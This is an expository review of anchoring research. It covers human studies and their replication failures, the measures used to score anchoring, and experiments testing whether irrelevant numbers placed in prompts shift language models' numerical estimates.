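# Do incidental numbers in prompts and training data steer the judgments of language models?

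## What an incidental number is and how its pull is measured

The anchoring effect is a shift of a numerical judgment toward a number that came before it. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested six language models for it with questions such as how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. The models received this question once after the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 64" and once after the same sentence with 79. Gandhi died at 78. If a model gives a lower age after 64 than after 79, its answer depends partly on a number that has nothing to do with the question. That would be a problem wherever people rely on numbers from models, such as price estimates, forecasts or grades for another model's output.

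Psychologists have studied the effect in people since the 1970s, and they call the number an anchor. *Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000) defines an anchor as a salient number presented before a numerical judgment, and anchoring as the judgment ending up too close to that number. We can therefore identify an anchor in a prompt before knowing whether it affected the judgment. Chapman and Johnson count only movement toward the number as anchoring. Movement away from it is a different effect, called contrast, and some of the formulas below mix the two.

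### Four kinds of anchor

Some anchors are more reasonable to use than others, and the least reasonable are numbers that are merely present, such as the digits in a product's name. Critcher and Gilovich (2008), in *Incidental environmental anchors*, reported that people expected to spend different amounts at a restaurant depending on whether it was called Studio 17 or Studio 97. But three later studies, in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?*, found no statistically significant effect of this sort.

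The slot machine that stopped on 64 is slightly different because a whole sentence draws attention to the number, though nothing connects it to the question. Both numbers are incidental, meaning that they carry no information about the answer and nobody asks the respondent to use them. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996), Wilson, Houston and colleagues called the pull of such numbers "basic anchoring" and complained that nearly all earlier experiments had tested something else.

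Many of those experiments used a comparison anchor. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 study, people first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below a number from a wheel of fortune, then gave their own estimate. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, gave language models the same two-step task, with questions such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. Even when the number is arbitrary, the comparison makes the respondent treat it as a possible answer.

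Other experiments used an informative anchor, a number that serves as evidence. Wilson and colleagues cite a study in which estate agents valued a house after reading its listing price. Listing prices often follow appraisals, so it is sensible for an agent to rely on one. Moving toward an informative anchor is not an error in itself, and whether the movement is too large depends on how good the evidence is.

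This ordering is useful, but it combines where the number comes from with whether anyone asks for a comparison, and these two features can vary separately. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2022) code them in different columns in *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset*, a collection of data from 96 human studies. The distinction also matters for interpreting studies of language models. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, presents identical numbers either as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. Jhang calls the random ones irrelevant, but they come with a higher-or-lower question, so they are comparison anchors, not incidental numbers.

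A number given without explanation is harder to classify. Someone asked "Was the telephone invented before or after 1830?" may assume that 1830 was chosen for a reason. Chapman and Johnson take this objection seriously, because it would make the anchoring effect a reasonable inference from the question. They prefer numbers with no conceivable link to the answer, since any effect of those is plainly a bias. One example is using digits from a respondent's own phone number before asking what year Attila the Hun was defeated.

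### What a language model does with a prompt

A language model receives a text, called the prompt, as a sequence of tokens. A token may be a word, a number, part of either, or a punctuation mark. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. To produce an answer, a program usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of this process, called sampling, the same prompt can yield 80 on one run and 120 on the next.

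An experimenter can deal with this by sampling many times. Huang and colleagues collect 100 answers per question in each condition. Owusu and Feldman avoid sampling altogether. They fix a list of nine candidate answers (for Gandhi's age 64, 67, 70, 72, 74, 76, 77, 78 and 79) and compute how probable the model makes each of them. A candidate with more tokens would be at a disadvantage, since every further token lowers the probability of the whole string, so they average the log probability over the candidate's L tokens:

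s(y) = (1/L) × Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

They then turn the nine scores into a probability distribution over the answers:

P(y) = exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(y′)), with the sum running over all nine candidates

The highest of these nine probabilities, before any anchor appears, is the model's certainty. A model can have high certainty and be wrong.

Scoring a fixed list of answers removes the randomness of sampling, but it makes the result depend on the list. The two anchors are the ends of the Gandhi list, so the model's average answer cannot go beyond either of them, and a model that already favours 78 can move up by only one year but down by fourteen. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, turned such questions into multiple choice with lettered options and averaged over 20 random orders of the options so that a preference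 for some letter would not be mistaken for anchoring. When they cut the list to two or three options, the measured shift had the wrong sign in some models.

Models also differ in their training. A base model has learned only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests. Training an existing model further on a smaller dataset is called fine-tuning, and it has many uses. Huang and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on conversations without the bias, hoping to remove it. An incidental number in fine-tuning data can change the model itself, and so its answers to prompts that contain no number, whereas a number in a prompt can affect only the answers to that prompt.

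### The anchoring index

The usual measure for comparison anchors goes back to 1995, when Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first collected estimates from a group that saw no anchor and then set the anchors for other people at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. The anchoring index compares the gap between the estimates with the gap between the anchors:

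anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The estimates are normally medians over many respondents or, for a model, over many samples. One of the questions Owusu and colleagues use has a true answer of 27 days and anchors of 15 and 49. If a model's estimate is 24 after the low anchor and 33 after the high one, the index is (33 − 24) / (49 − 15) = 9/34 ≈ 0.26, so the gap between the estimates is about a quarter of the gap between the anchors. An index of 0 means no pull, and 1 means full copying. A negative index means that the estimate was lower after the high anchor than after the low one. Huang and colleagues give a typical range of 0.4 to 0.6 for people facing comparison anchors.

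Jhang uses a logarithmic version:

log index = (ln estimate after high anchor − ln estimate after low anchor) / (ln high anchor − ln low anchor)

For the same figures, the log index is ln(33/24) / ln(49/15) = 0.318/1.184 = 0.27, almost the same as the ordinary index. The two differ more when the anchors are far apart. With anchors of 10 and 1,000, a rise in the estimate from 20 to 40 gives an ordinary index of 0.02 and a rise from 200 to 400 gives 0.20, while the log index is 0.15 in both cases because the estimate doubles. The log index suits quantities that people think of in ratios, such as populations or prices, but it requires all the numbers to be positive.

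The choice of anchors also matters. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes a design that starts with 10 and 65, the pair familiar from the question about African countries, and shifts it up to 35 and 90. The gap stays at 55, so the denominator doesn't change and effects are easier to compare. The shift also makes a model's answers less likely to benefit from the original pair having appeared in its training data.

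Neither index shows how far each anchor moved the estimate. If the model's estimate without any anchor is 32 days, the low anchor moved it by eight days and the high anchor by one. If it is 25, the low anchor moved it by one day and the high anchor by eight. Using the true answer as the starting point instead would confuse ignorance with anchoring. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) lists a score of this kind among several in use, which divides the distance from anchor to estimate by the distance from anchor to truth. A score of 0 means the respondent repeated the anchor, and 1 means the respondent gave the true answer. A model that would have said 20 days anyway gets (20 − 15) / (27 − 15) = 0.42 after the low anchor, which wrongly suggests that the anchor pulled its estimate more than halfway from the truth.

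### Shifts in the whole distribution

An experimenter who has probabilities for every candidate answer can measure the effect of a single anchor against a control prompt without one. The expected value is the average of the candidates, each weighted by its probability:

EV = Σ P(v) × v

Owusu and colleagues subtract the control's expected value from the anchored one and divide by the width of the list, so that questions about days and questions about kilometres become comparable:

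normalised EV shift = (EV with anchor − EV of control) / (highest candidate − lowest candidate)

Anchoring then appears as a negative shift after a low anchor and a positive shift after a high one. Owusu and Feldman instead divide by the control's expected value and set the signs so that a positive result always means movement toward the anchor.

Both papers also report the total variation distance, which is half the sum of all the changes in probability:

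TVD = ½ × Σ |P(v with anchor) − P(v in control)|

It runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. It captures changes that leave the average the same, such as a shift of probability from the middle of the list to both ends, but it doesn't show which way the answers moved. The made-up figures below use the 27-day question with only three candidates, and show two ways a model's distribution might change after the anchor 49.

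| Prompt | P(15) | P(27) | P(49) | EV | Normalised shift | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 29.5 | – | – |
| After 49, moving toward it | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 33.4 | +0.11 | 0.15 |
| After 49, moving away from it | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 26.6 | −0.09 | 0.15 |

The total variation distance is the same in both cases, though only one is anchoring. Owusu and Feldman found that, after low anchors, one instruction-tuned model moved toward the anchor on exactly half the questions. They concede that in such cases the distance may reflect general instability.

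### Direction and the matched control

Sampling makes the trouble with undirected measures worse. For incidental numbers Huang and colleagues pair each answer given with the number (v₁) with one given without it (v₀), and average the relative difference, ignoring its sign:

relative error = mean of |v₁ − v₀| / v₀

Suppose a model answers 80 or 120 with equal chance, regardless of any mention of slot machines in the prompt. In half of the pairs, the two answers match, so the difference is 0%. In a quarter, the answer goes from 80 to 120, a difference of 50%, and in the other quarter it goes from 120 to 80, a difference of 33%. The average is (0 + 0 + 50 + 33) / 4, or 21%, even though the number in the prompt had no effect. Taking more samples wouldn't remove this 21% but would only estimate it more precisely.

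Huang and colleagues count a question as anchored when the relative error exceeds 20% and a paired t-test, which takes direction into account, gives p < 0.05. The t-test would keep the imaginary model from being counted as anchored about nineteen times out of twenty. It is less effective when a model's answers have a tiny real shift and a lot of noise, because the shift makes the result significant and the noise makes the shift look large. Huang and colleagues also take the absolute value of the anchoring index, so a model that estimates 33 after the low anchor and 24 after the high one scores 0.26, as if it had followed its anchors.

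A signed measure lets the noise cancel. The imaginary model averages 100 both with and without the number, so the expected difference is zero, and with 100 answers on each side the observed difference will seldom exceed 6 in either direction. The averaging has to come before the division. Dropping the absolute-value bars from the relative error still leaves (50 − 33) / 4, or about 4%, because the rise from 80 to 120 is a larger fraction of its starting value than the fall from 120 to 80.

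That deals with noise, but not with the effect of the words around the number. Huang and colleagues, and Owusu and Feldman, compare the question preceded by the slot-machine sentence with the bare question, so any effect of the sentence itself is attributed to the number. A matched control prevents this by repeating the anchored prompt word for word, with a non-numeric filler of the same length in place of the number. Owusu and colleagues use a string of X's with as many tokens as the number, and a separate control for each anchor because low and high numbers may split into tokens differently.

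Suppose the expected answer is 30 days for the bare question, 28 when the slot machine stops on a string of X's, and 31 when it stops on 49. The anchor seems to add one day compared with the bare question, but it adds three compared with the matched control, the string of X's, because the talk of slot machines lowers the answer by two. The X's are not a number, however, and any number, high or low, could conceivably raise the answer. If so, the shifts after the low and the high anchor would both be positive, and the difference between them would show how much of the movement depends on the number's value.

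## What incidental numbers do to people

In the wheel of fortune experiment from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people compared the share of African countries in the United Nations with the number a wheel stopped on (the anchor), then estimated the share. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped on 10 and 45% when it stopped on 65. The anchoring index, which is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors, was 20/55, or 0.36. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Most later work on anchoring uses the same two steps of comparison and estimate.

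Chapman and Johnson note that the comparison in the first step makes sure that people attend to the number and compare it with the quantity in question. An experiment with this step therefore can't show whether seeing the number would have been enough to affect their judgment. This matters because people constantly see numbers that have nothing to do with what they are judging, and hardly anyone asks them to compare the two.

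### Shirts, phones and restaurants

In 2008, Critcher and Gilovich reported three studies that left out the comparison. In the first, people saw a picture of a college football player and judged how likely he was to sack (tackle) the opposing quarterback in a play-off game. They rated a sack more likely when his shirt number was 94 than when it was 54. In the second, people estimated what share of a phone's sales would come from the domestic market, and gave higher estimates when the phone had a higher model number. The third was the restaurant study with Studio 17 and Studio 97.

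In the first study, people who knew a lot about football were still influenced by the number. In the restaurant study, the effect did not depend on whether people could later recall the number. Critcher and Gilovich concluded that some effects of incidental numbers are more robust than earlier research had suggested.

Klein and colleagues repeated the phone study on a much larger scale in *Many Labs 2* (2018), a project that tested 28 published findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Reviewers approved each procedure before anyone collected data, and the project tested each finding in about half of its 125 samples. The usual measure of effect size here is d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.30 in Critcher and Gilovich's phone study and 0.04 in the replication, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.09. If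 people's guesses have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the original effect is a gap of six points and the new one is less than one. The procedures could detect effects, since 15 of the 28 findings were statistically significant in the original direction.

Still, a null result can have an uninteresting cause, such as participants clicking through the questions without reading them. To guard against this, Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo also tested standard comparison anchors in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?* These had strong effects, unlike the incidental numbers, so the method could detect anchoring when people had to think about the number.

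The same paper also reports a failed attempt to replicate a follow-up to the restaurant study. That follow-up, *Seemingly incidental anchoring* (Dogerlioglu-Demir and Koçaş, 2014), had extended the claim from what people expect to spend to what they are willing to pay.

### Numbers that people read, copied or checked

The "basic anchoring" experiments of Wilson and colleagues dropped the comparison twelve years before Critcher and Gilovich did, and they made people work with the number first. These experiments remain the best evidence that an uninformative number can affect a judgment without a comparison.

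In the first experiment, 116 students drew a slip of paper from a bag in a mock quiz show. The slip always said 1,930, except in a control group, whose slip told them to skip a round. Some students compared 1,930 with the number of countries in the United Nations, and others compared it with the number of physicians in the local phone book. All of them then estimated the number of countries, which was 159 at the time. Among students who knew little about the subject, the number raised estimates after both comparisons. The effect, as a correlation, was r = 0.37 after the comparison with countries and r = 0.25 after the comparison with physicians, and the difference was not significant. Students who knew more showed no effect.

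Comparing 1,930 with a number of physicians may, however, have led students to compare it with the number of countries too. The second experiment therefore gave 549 students an "ID number" between 1928 and 1935, which they copied from a sticky note onto their questionnaire. They then checked one of its features before estimating how many physicians the phone book listed:

- whether the ink was red or blue
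- whether the number had four digits
- whether it was greater than 100
- whether it was greater than 1920 or, for some students, 1940
- whether it was greater than the number of physicians

The last of these is an ordinary comparison anchor, and it had the largest effect (r = 0.48), followed by checking the number against 1920 or 1940 (0.29) and checking the ink colour (0.16). Wilson and colleagues concluded that the effect grows with attention to the number, but their data support this less well than the ordering suggests. The comparison group differed from every other group, but the four groups that made no such comparison did not differ significantly from one another. Neither checking the ink colour nor counting the digits requires reading the number as a quantity, yet only checking the ink colour raised estimates significantly above the control group's.

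In the third experiment, 110 students copied numbers around 4,500 for what they thought was a study of handwriting. They then estimated how many students at their university would get cancer within 40 years. Copying five pages of seven numbers each raised the estimates slightly (r = 0.19, p < 0.05), but copying one page did not. Even five pages had no significant effect on later questions. Wilson and colleagues suggest that by then the students had their own cancer estimate in mind, which competed with the numbers they had copied.

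All these anchors were high. Without a low anchor for comparison, we can't tell a pull toward 4,500 from a tendency to give larger answers after handling numbers of any size. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only increases, though they see no reason to expect low anchors to work differently.

Brewer and Chapman answered in 2002 with *The Fragile Basic Anchoring Effect*. Oppenheimer, LeBoeuf and Brewer (2008) also describe the effect as fragile, but they cite that same paper when they say it has been replicated several times. This is compatible with the later failures, because an effect that takes 35 copied numbers to produce may well be absent when the number is part of a restaurant's name.

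### Numbers too brief to see

If exposure to a number were enough to shift people's judgments, a number they didn't consciously notice might shift them too. Mussweiler and Englich reported such a subliminal effect in 2005. Their participants watched flickering letters for a minute while considering the price of a middle-class car, and the screen flashed a price ten times for 33 milliseconds each. Their estimates moved toward the hidden price. A year later, Reitsma-van Rooijen and Daamen flashed 10 or 90 for 17 milliseconds before people judged the probability that a lung plague would recur in India within a year. They found an effect only when they told people to answer quickly, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result because Mussweiler and Englich had told their participants to take their time.

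Röseler, Schütz and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, repeated both experiments with more than twice as many people. Participants who were flashed the high price of €40,000 gave an average estimate of €19,374, while those flashed the low price of €10,000 gave an average of €24,385. This difference is the opposite of an anchoring effect, and it was not significant. Some participants saw the numbers, since on average they identified 5.73 out of ten and guessing would give five. If attention to a number helps it act as an anchor, this should have made an effect easier to find. In the plague experiment, neither the anchor nor its combination with time pressure had a significant effect.

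The table shows these results beside those for the phone. A negative d means people gave lower estimates after the higher number. The original figure for the car combines two studies, one of which asked about temperature instead of price.

| Judgment | Original d | Replication d | People in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone's domestic sales | 0.30 | 0.04 | Thousands |
| Car price | 0.69 | −0.15 | 165 |
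| Plague, answering quickly | 0.87 | 0.10 | 91 |
| Plague, no time pressure | −0.28 | 0.23 | 79 |

### Publication bias

Publication bias partly explains the early successes. If journals mostly publish significant results, small studies tend to appear only when chance has made their effects look large. Röseler and colleagues list the p-values of the three original subliminal findings as 0.041, 0.050 and 0.025. A real, sizeable effect should produce many values far below 0.05, so three values in this range are suspicious.

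The evidence for incidental numbers has a similar pattern. Kvarven and colleagues (2020) compared a meta-analysis of this literature with the Many Labs 2 result and got contradictory answers. The meta-analysis gave a d of 0.40 even after a correction for publication bias, ten times the replication's 0.04. The blog post *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (Replication Index, 2021) traces the discrepancy to the way the meta-analysis had coded its studies. The post recodes them by the test that each paper used to support its main claim, and fits a line relating a study's effect to its standard error:

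expected effect = 0.039 + 1.68 × standard error

Effects here are measured on a scale close to that of correlations. A study of 103 people has a standard error of 0.1, so the fitted line predicts an effect of about 0.21. With 10,003 people, the standard error is 0.01 and the predicted effect falls to 0.06. The line's constant, 0.039, is the estimate for an infinitely large study, and it does not differ significantly from zero.

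A line like this could also arise if researchers chose small samples when they had good reason to expect large effects. But the post's other analysis supports the same conclusion. The published studies reported significant results 73% of the time, and many of those results were only just significant. From their distribution, the post estimates that only 6% of all tests of incidental anchoring would succeed, compared with 5% by chance alone. The number of published successes is therefore poor evidence for the effect, although the confidence interval reaches up to 26%, so some of the original findings could still be true.

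### Comparison anchors hold up

None of this applies to the two-step task. Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* gathered 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of which compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect is 0.825 on a scale nearly identical to d, and it stays large after corrections for publication bias. Effects differ greatly between studies, and the paper reports reduced or null effects for incidental numbers. In 2014, an earlier Many Labs project by Klein and colleagues repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's estimation questions with about 5,000 people and also found large effects. Participants learned whether the true answer was above or below the anchor, which gave them some real information.

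Comparison anchors influence estimates even when they are too absurd to be taken as helpful hints. Chapman and Johnson describe an experiment in which people were asked when Einstein first visited the United States. The anchors 1215 and 1992 had effects as large as 1905 and 1939. Oppenheimer cites another experiment in which an anchor of 558 degrees influenced estimates of the average temperature in San Francisco. The effect also occurs outside questionnaires. In *The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR‐Based Task*, people judged the height of platforms in virtual reality and gave higher estimates after high anchors.

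People also find these anchors hard to resist. In the last two experiments by Wilson and colleagues, students had to compare the anchor with the number of physicians, although both experiments are often cited as evidence about basic anchoring. In one, the student with the most accurate answer won a dinner for two, but this incentive had no effect on the anchoring. In the other, students received various warnings about anchoring. One group gave estimates before the warning, averaging 745 physicians, and could revise them afterward. Their average fell but stayed well above that of the group without an anchor, which was about 220. Most students in these experiments believed that other people were more susceptible to anchoring than they were.

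Schley and Weingarten are less pessimistic about remedies. Across the literature, they find smaller effects where researchers tried to counter the bias or paid participants for accuracy. An earlier version of their paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, includes a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, in which attempts to counter the bias reduced it but payment did not.

### The dispute over prices

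The size of a comparison anchor's effect on what people will pay is less certain. In a well-known 2003 study, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked students whether they would pay a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, then asked them the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more. The digits are arbitrary, but the first question makes them a comparison anchor, so even a perfect replication would not support incidental anchoring.

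Later results are mixed. Those Collins lists in *Replicating anchoring effects* include a field experiment with peanuts and sports cards that found no effect, and a repetition with six common goods that found a smaller one. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated another of the 2003 studies, in which people named the payment they would want for listening to an annoying sound. The anchors were 10 and 50 cents. Valuations differed by 28.57% between the two groups, which was about half the original difference and not statistically significant (p = 0.253). The researchers called the result a failure to replicate.

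In a 2013 post on their blog Data Colada, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson object that the replication's result was merely imprecise. Nearly half of the valuations were 10 cents or less, and they could not fall below zero. People also round, so an anchor that doubled someone's price from 3 to 6 cents would go unnoticed if both became 5. The original effect was d = 0.94. The replication found d = 0.26, but its confidence interval extends up to 0.64, so it can't rule out a sizeable effect. Simonsohn and colleagues add that four of the five studies in the 2003 paper had p-values below 0.01 and the fifth was below 0.02, which is hard to explain by selective reporting.

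I see no problem with this as a defence against the charge of a false positive, but it does not support the original effect size of 0.94, which is well outside the replication's interval.

 The dispute is about how large the effect is and when it occurs.

Anchoring may occur only when the number does not look too random. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at a price plainly set by chance, and found no anchoring. People may treat a social security number as if the experimenter chose it for a reason, though the evidence for this is inconsistent. In one of two studies that Chapman and Johnson describe, people who thought a random anchor was informative moved further toward it, and in the other they moved less. Anchoring may also require that no real money is at stake, going by the title of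 *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*. However, Simonsohn and colleagues mention a successful replication with real decisions.

### Three explanations of anchoring

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for anchoring, and these differ in what they imply for a number that nobody attends to.

Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation was insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move toward a better answer and stop too early, perhaps at the first value that seems plausible. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turn this into a formula in which a person makes jumps of equal size with a pause between them:

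adjustment after time t = (number of jumps completed by time t) × (size of a jump)

The person stops adjusting after a certain number of jumps. Suppose someone estimating the length of a river starts from 1,000 km, jumps 200 km every two seconds and stops after five jumps. Given enough time, this person answers 2,000 km. With only five seconds, the person makes two jumps and answers 1,400 km. Anchoring should therefore be stronger when people have less time.

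Four experiments with 898 people found no such effect of time. In the one about rivers, the anchors were half or twice the true length, and high anchors raised the estimates by 1,567 km on average. People given two minutes for the whole list of 30 rivers were not significantly more anchored than people with no limit. However, most of those with the limit got through only 12 to 17 rivers, so they may not have hurried over each one, and the group didn't report feeling more time pressure. This weakens the river test, but the other three experiments limited the time for each question and also found no effect. Röseler and colleagues recommend discarding the model in its current form, though they still consider adjustment the most promising idea. The failures with shirts and phones are not evidence against the model, because it predicts no effect from a number people don't attend to. They have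 to start from an anchor to adjust away from it.

The selective accessibility theory attributes anchoring to memory. Someone asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 km considers whether it might be about that long, and so thinks of facts that fit a long river. Those facts are still in mind when the person makes an estimate. On this account too, a number should have little effect without a comparison. Mussweiler and Englich nevertheless used the theory to explain subliminal anchoring, arguing that a hidden number could bring related facts to mind by itself. This flexibility makes the theory hard to test. Researchers have used it to predict both that mental exhaustion strengthens anchoring and that it weakens it, and a preregistered experiment found no effect. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) could not reproduce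 one of the main findings supporting the theory, and Röseler and colleagues regard it as falsified.

Numeric priming is the simplest of the three explanations and the only one that clearly predicts an effect of incidental numbers. On this account, seeing a number makes it and similar numbers come to mind more easily, regardless of what it referred to. In Kahneman and Knetsch's variant, the number has its effect only when a person is asked a question and, while searching for an answer, picks up whatever number is in short-term memory. Oppenheimer and colleagues propose instead that the anchor primes a general sense of size. In one of their experiments, people who had drawn a long line gave higher estimates afterwards than people who had drawn a short one.

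The strongest evidence against numeric priming comes from the replication failures and from experiments in which the number's meaning matters. Kahneman and Knetsch asked some residents of Toronto whether they would pay $25 to clean up lakes, and others whether they would pay $200. When the residents then estimated the average contribution, they gave $14 after the low figure and $36 after the high one. When they instead estimated the percentage of people who would pay $100, the answers were 24% and 29%, which Chapman and Johnson count as no anchoring. If 200 had only made large numbers more available, the percentages should have risen as well. The five experiments in *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* tested a number and its meaning separately and together. Neither a number alone nor a phrase that suggested the relevant meaning without a number had an effect, but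 the two together produced anchoring.

These tests do not strongly support any single theory, but they consistently show that a number influences people most when they consider it as a possible answer to the question.

### What the null results leave open

Many Labs 2 shows that a phone's model number has at most a very small average effect on sales estimates, though the effect may not be exactly zero. An experiment would need about 20,000 people to detect a d of 0.04 four times out of five. The subliminal replications are far less precise. Their combined confidence interval, from −0.21 to 0.22, excludes the large effects in the original papers but does not exclude effects several times larger than the model number's.

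An average effect near zero can also hide shifts in both directions. Wilson and colleagues point out that people who notice an irrelevant influence may overcorrect for it. If some people move toward a number and others move away from it, their shifts will partly cancel out.

We can conclude little from the results about numbers that people have to process at length, such as the five pages in the handwriting study, or about numbers that bear some relation to the question. The Replication Index post describes an analysis of 1,477 classic cars at auction, in which the price of the previous car influenced the bids for the next one (d of about 0.2). The previous car was of a different vintage, but it was still a classic car, and the bidders had just been following its price.

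The null results are a weak guide to how language models behave. The 97 in a restaurant's name may have no effect on people because they can read it without giving it any thought, but a language model computes its answer from all the tokens in the prompt, including the number. Only experiments on models can show whether the number changes the answer.

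## Experiments that put an irrelevant number before a question

Most of the evidence on incidental numbers in prompts comes from two groups of researchers. Both put a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" directly before a factual question and compare the answers with those to a prompt without the number. The answers change, at least in smaller models, but it is harder to tell how much of the change is a pull toward the number.

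### Forty questions from SynAnchors

Huang and colleagues built a dataset, SynAnchors, that includes 40 questions paired with irrelevant numbers. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated candidate questions from a few human examples. People then checked the facts and kept questions whose answers models were unlikely to know. One prompt begins "The number of notifications on your phone: 514", then asks how many centimetres the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter (the correct answer is 15). Another begins "The number of socks in your drawer: 939", then asks how many billion trees the Amazon rainforest has (390).

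Each model answered every question 100 times with the extra line and 100 times without it, under instructions to give only a number and never refuse. Huang and colleagues removed the highest 15% and lowest 15% of answers, then counted a question as anchored if the relative error was above 20% and a t-test gave p < 0.05. The table gives results for seven of their eleven models.

| Model | Anchored questions | Average relative error |
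|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 67.5% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.0% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.0% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 12.8% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 5.0% | 8% |

The share of questions on which a model counts as anchored falls steeply as models get larger. Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), counts as anchored on 27 of the 40 questions. The four models with seven or eight billion parameters range from 29% to 45%. Qwen3 counts as anchored on only two questions in its thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Huang and colleagues credit reasoning with reducing the effect, but DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before answering, did no better than GPT-4o, which does not reason first.

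Noise may explain some of the trend. Relative error counts misses in either direction, so erratic answers inflate it, and weaker models tend to be more erratic. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, asked three OpenAI models to forecast quantities such as temperatures and share prices, 30 times per question, with a helpful fact in the prompt. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave practically the same answer all 30 times in 78 of 108 cases. The weaker GPT-3.5 did so in about a quarter of its cases.

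The t-test should limit false alarms to about one question in twenty, but removing extreme answers first makes them more common. Huang and colleagues describe the removal as preprocessing, so it presumably came before the test. The remaining answers vary less than the model's full set of answers, so small chance differences can pass as real ones. For answers that follow a bell curve, the false alarm rate rises to about one in five. A model that ignored the number could then show a false effect on eight of the 40 questions, provided its answers also varied enough to pass the 20% threshold. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 all score at or below this level, so their results are weak evidence of an effect. The smallest models score far above it, so the extra line clearly did change their answers.

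Even there, something other than the number may explain the effect, since the comparison prompt omits the whole line. "The number of socks in your drawer: 939" looks like an entry in a list of quantities, and a model could treat a question about the number of trees as the next entry. Each published example also has only one anchor, far above the true answer. If a model gave larger answers after any number, the results would look the same as a pull toward 939.

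Huang and colleagues also tried several remedies on two of the models. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to think carefully raised its share of anchored questions from 29% to 34%, asking it to reconsider its answer raised the share to 41%, and giving it background knowledge raised it to 62%. The last increase probably doesn't mean that the irrelevant number had more influence. One of the background facts, that the UK has about 27.8 million households, contains a number of its own, and a score that ignores the direction of a change can't distinguish a better-informed answer from an anchored one. Fine-tuning on unbiased conversations was the only remedy that lowered the share in both models, to 25% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 35% to 27.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, but these drops amount to only two or three questions.

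### Certainty matters more than accuracy

Owusu and Feldman wanted to predict which answers an irrelevant number would change. They took 50 questions and their low and high anchors from experiments on people, and used the slot-machine sentence for every question. They tested six Llama and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each family had a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a distilled model, which was trained on the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

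For each question, such as how old Gandhi was when he died, the researchers first recorded the model's certainty without the sentence about a slot machine. They then added the sentence and measured how much the probabilities of the nine candidate answers changed, using the total variation distance, which has a maximum of 1.

Across the 600 combinations of model, question and anchor, the distribution changed less when certainty was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in certainty was associated with a decrease of about 0.04 in the distance, or 0.05 after adjusting for differences between models and questions. Accuracy made no significant difference once the analysis included certainty (p = 0.48). The slot machine's number should therefore have about the same effect on a model that wrongly answers that Gandhi died at 72 as on one that correctly answers 78, if both are highly certain.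 The main findings held when Owusu and Feldman extended the test to 99 questions.

Arithmetic explains some of this relationship. Suppose there are only two candidates and the slot machine triples the odds of one of them. If that candidate started at 50%, it rises 25 percentage points to 75%. If it started at 2%, because the model was nearly certain of the other answer, it rises only about four points to about 6%. The same change in odds therefore shifts the probabilities less when the model is more certain, so the correlation doesn't show that a more certain model is better at disregarding the number. Low certainty is still a useful warning sign, because the final probabilities determine what the model answers.

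The accuracy result is also less surprising than it sounds, because the list of candidate answers limits how wrong a model can be. The ages listed for Gandhi all lie between 64 and 79, so no model can miss the true answer of 78 by more than 14 years, even if it would have answered 50 without the list.

Owusu and Feldman conclude that training after the base stage strengthens the link between certainty and resistance. Their results for individual models support this only for Qwen, where the effect of certainty is −0.023 in the base model and −0.084 in the instruction-tuned one. In Llama, the two effects are nearly the same (−0.055 and −0.053). They suggest that the two base models express certainty on different scales, which would hide the link in a pooled analysis.

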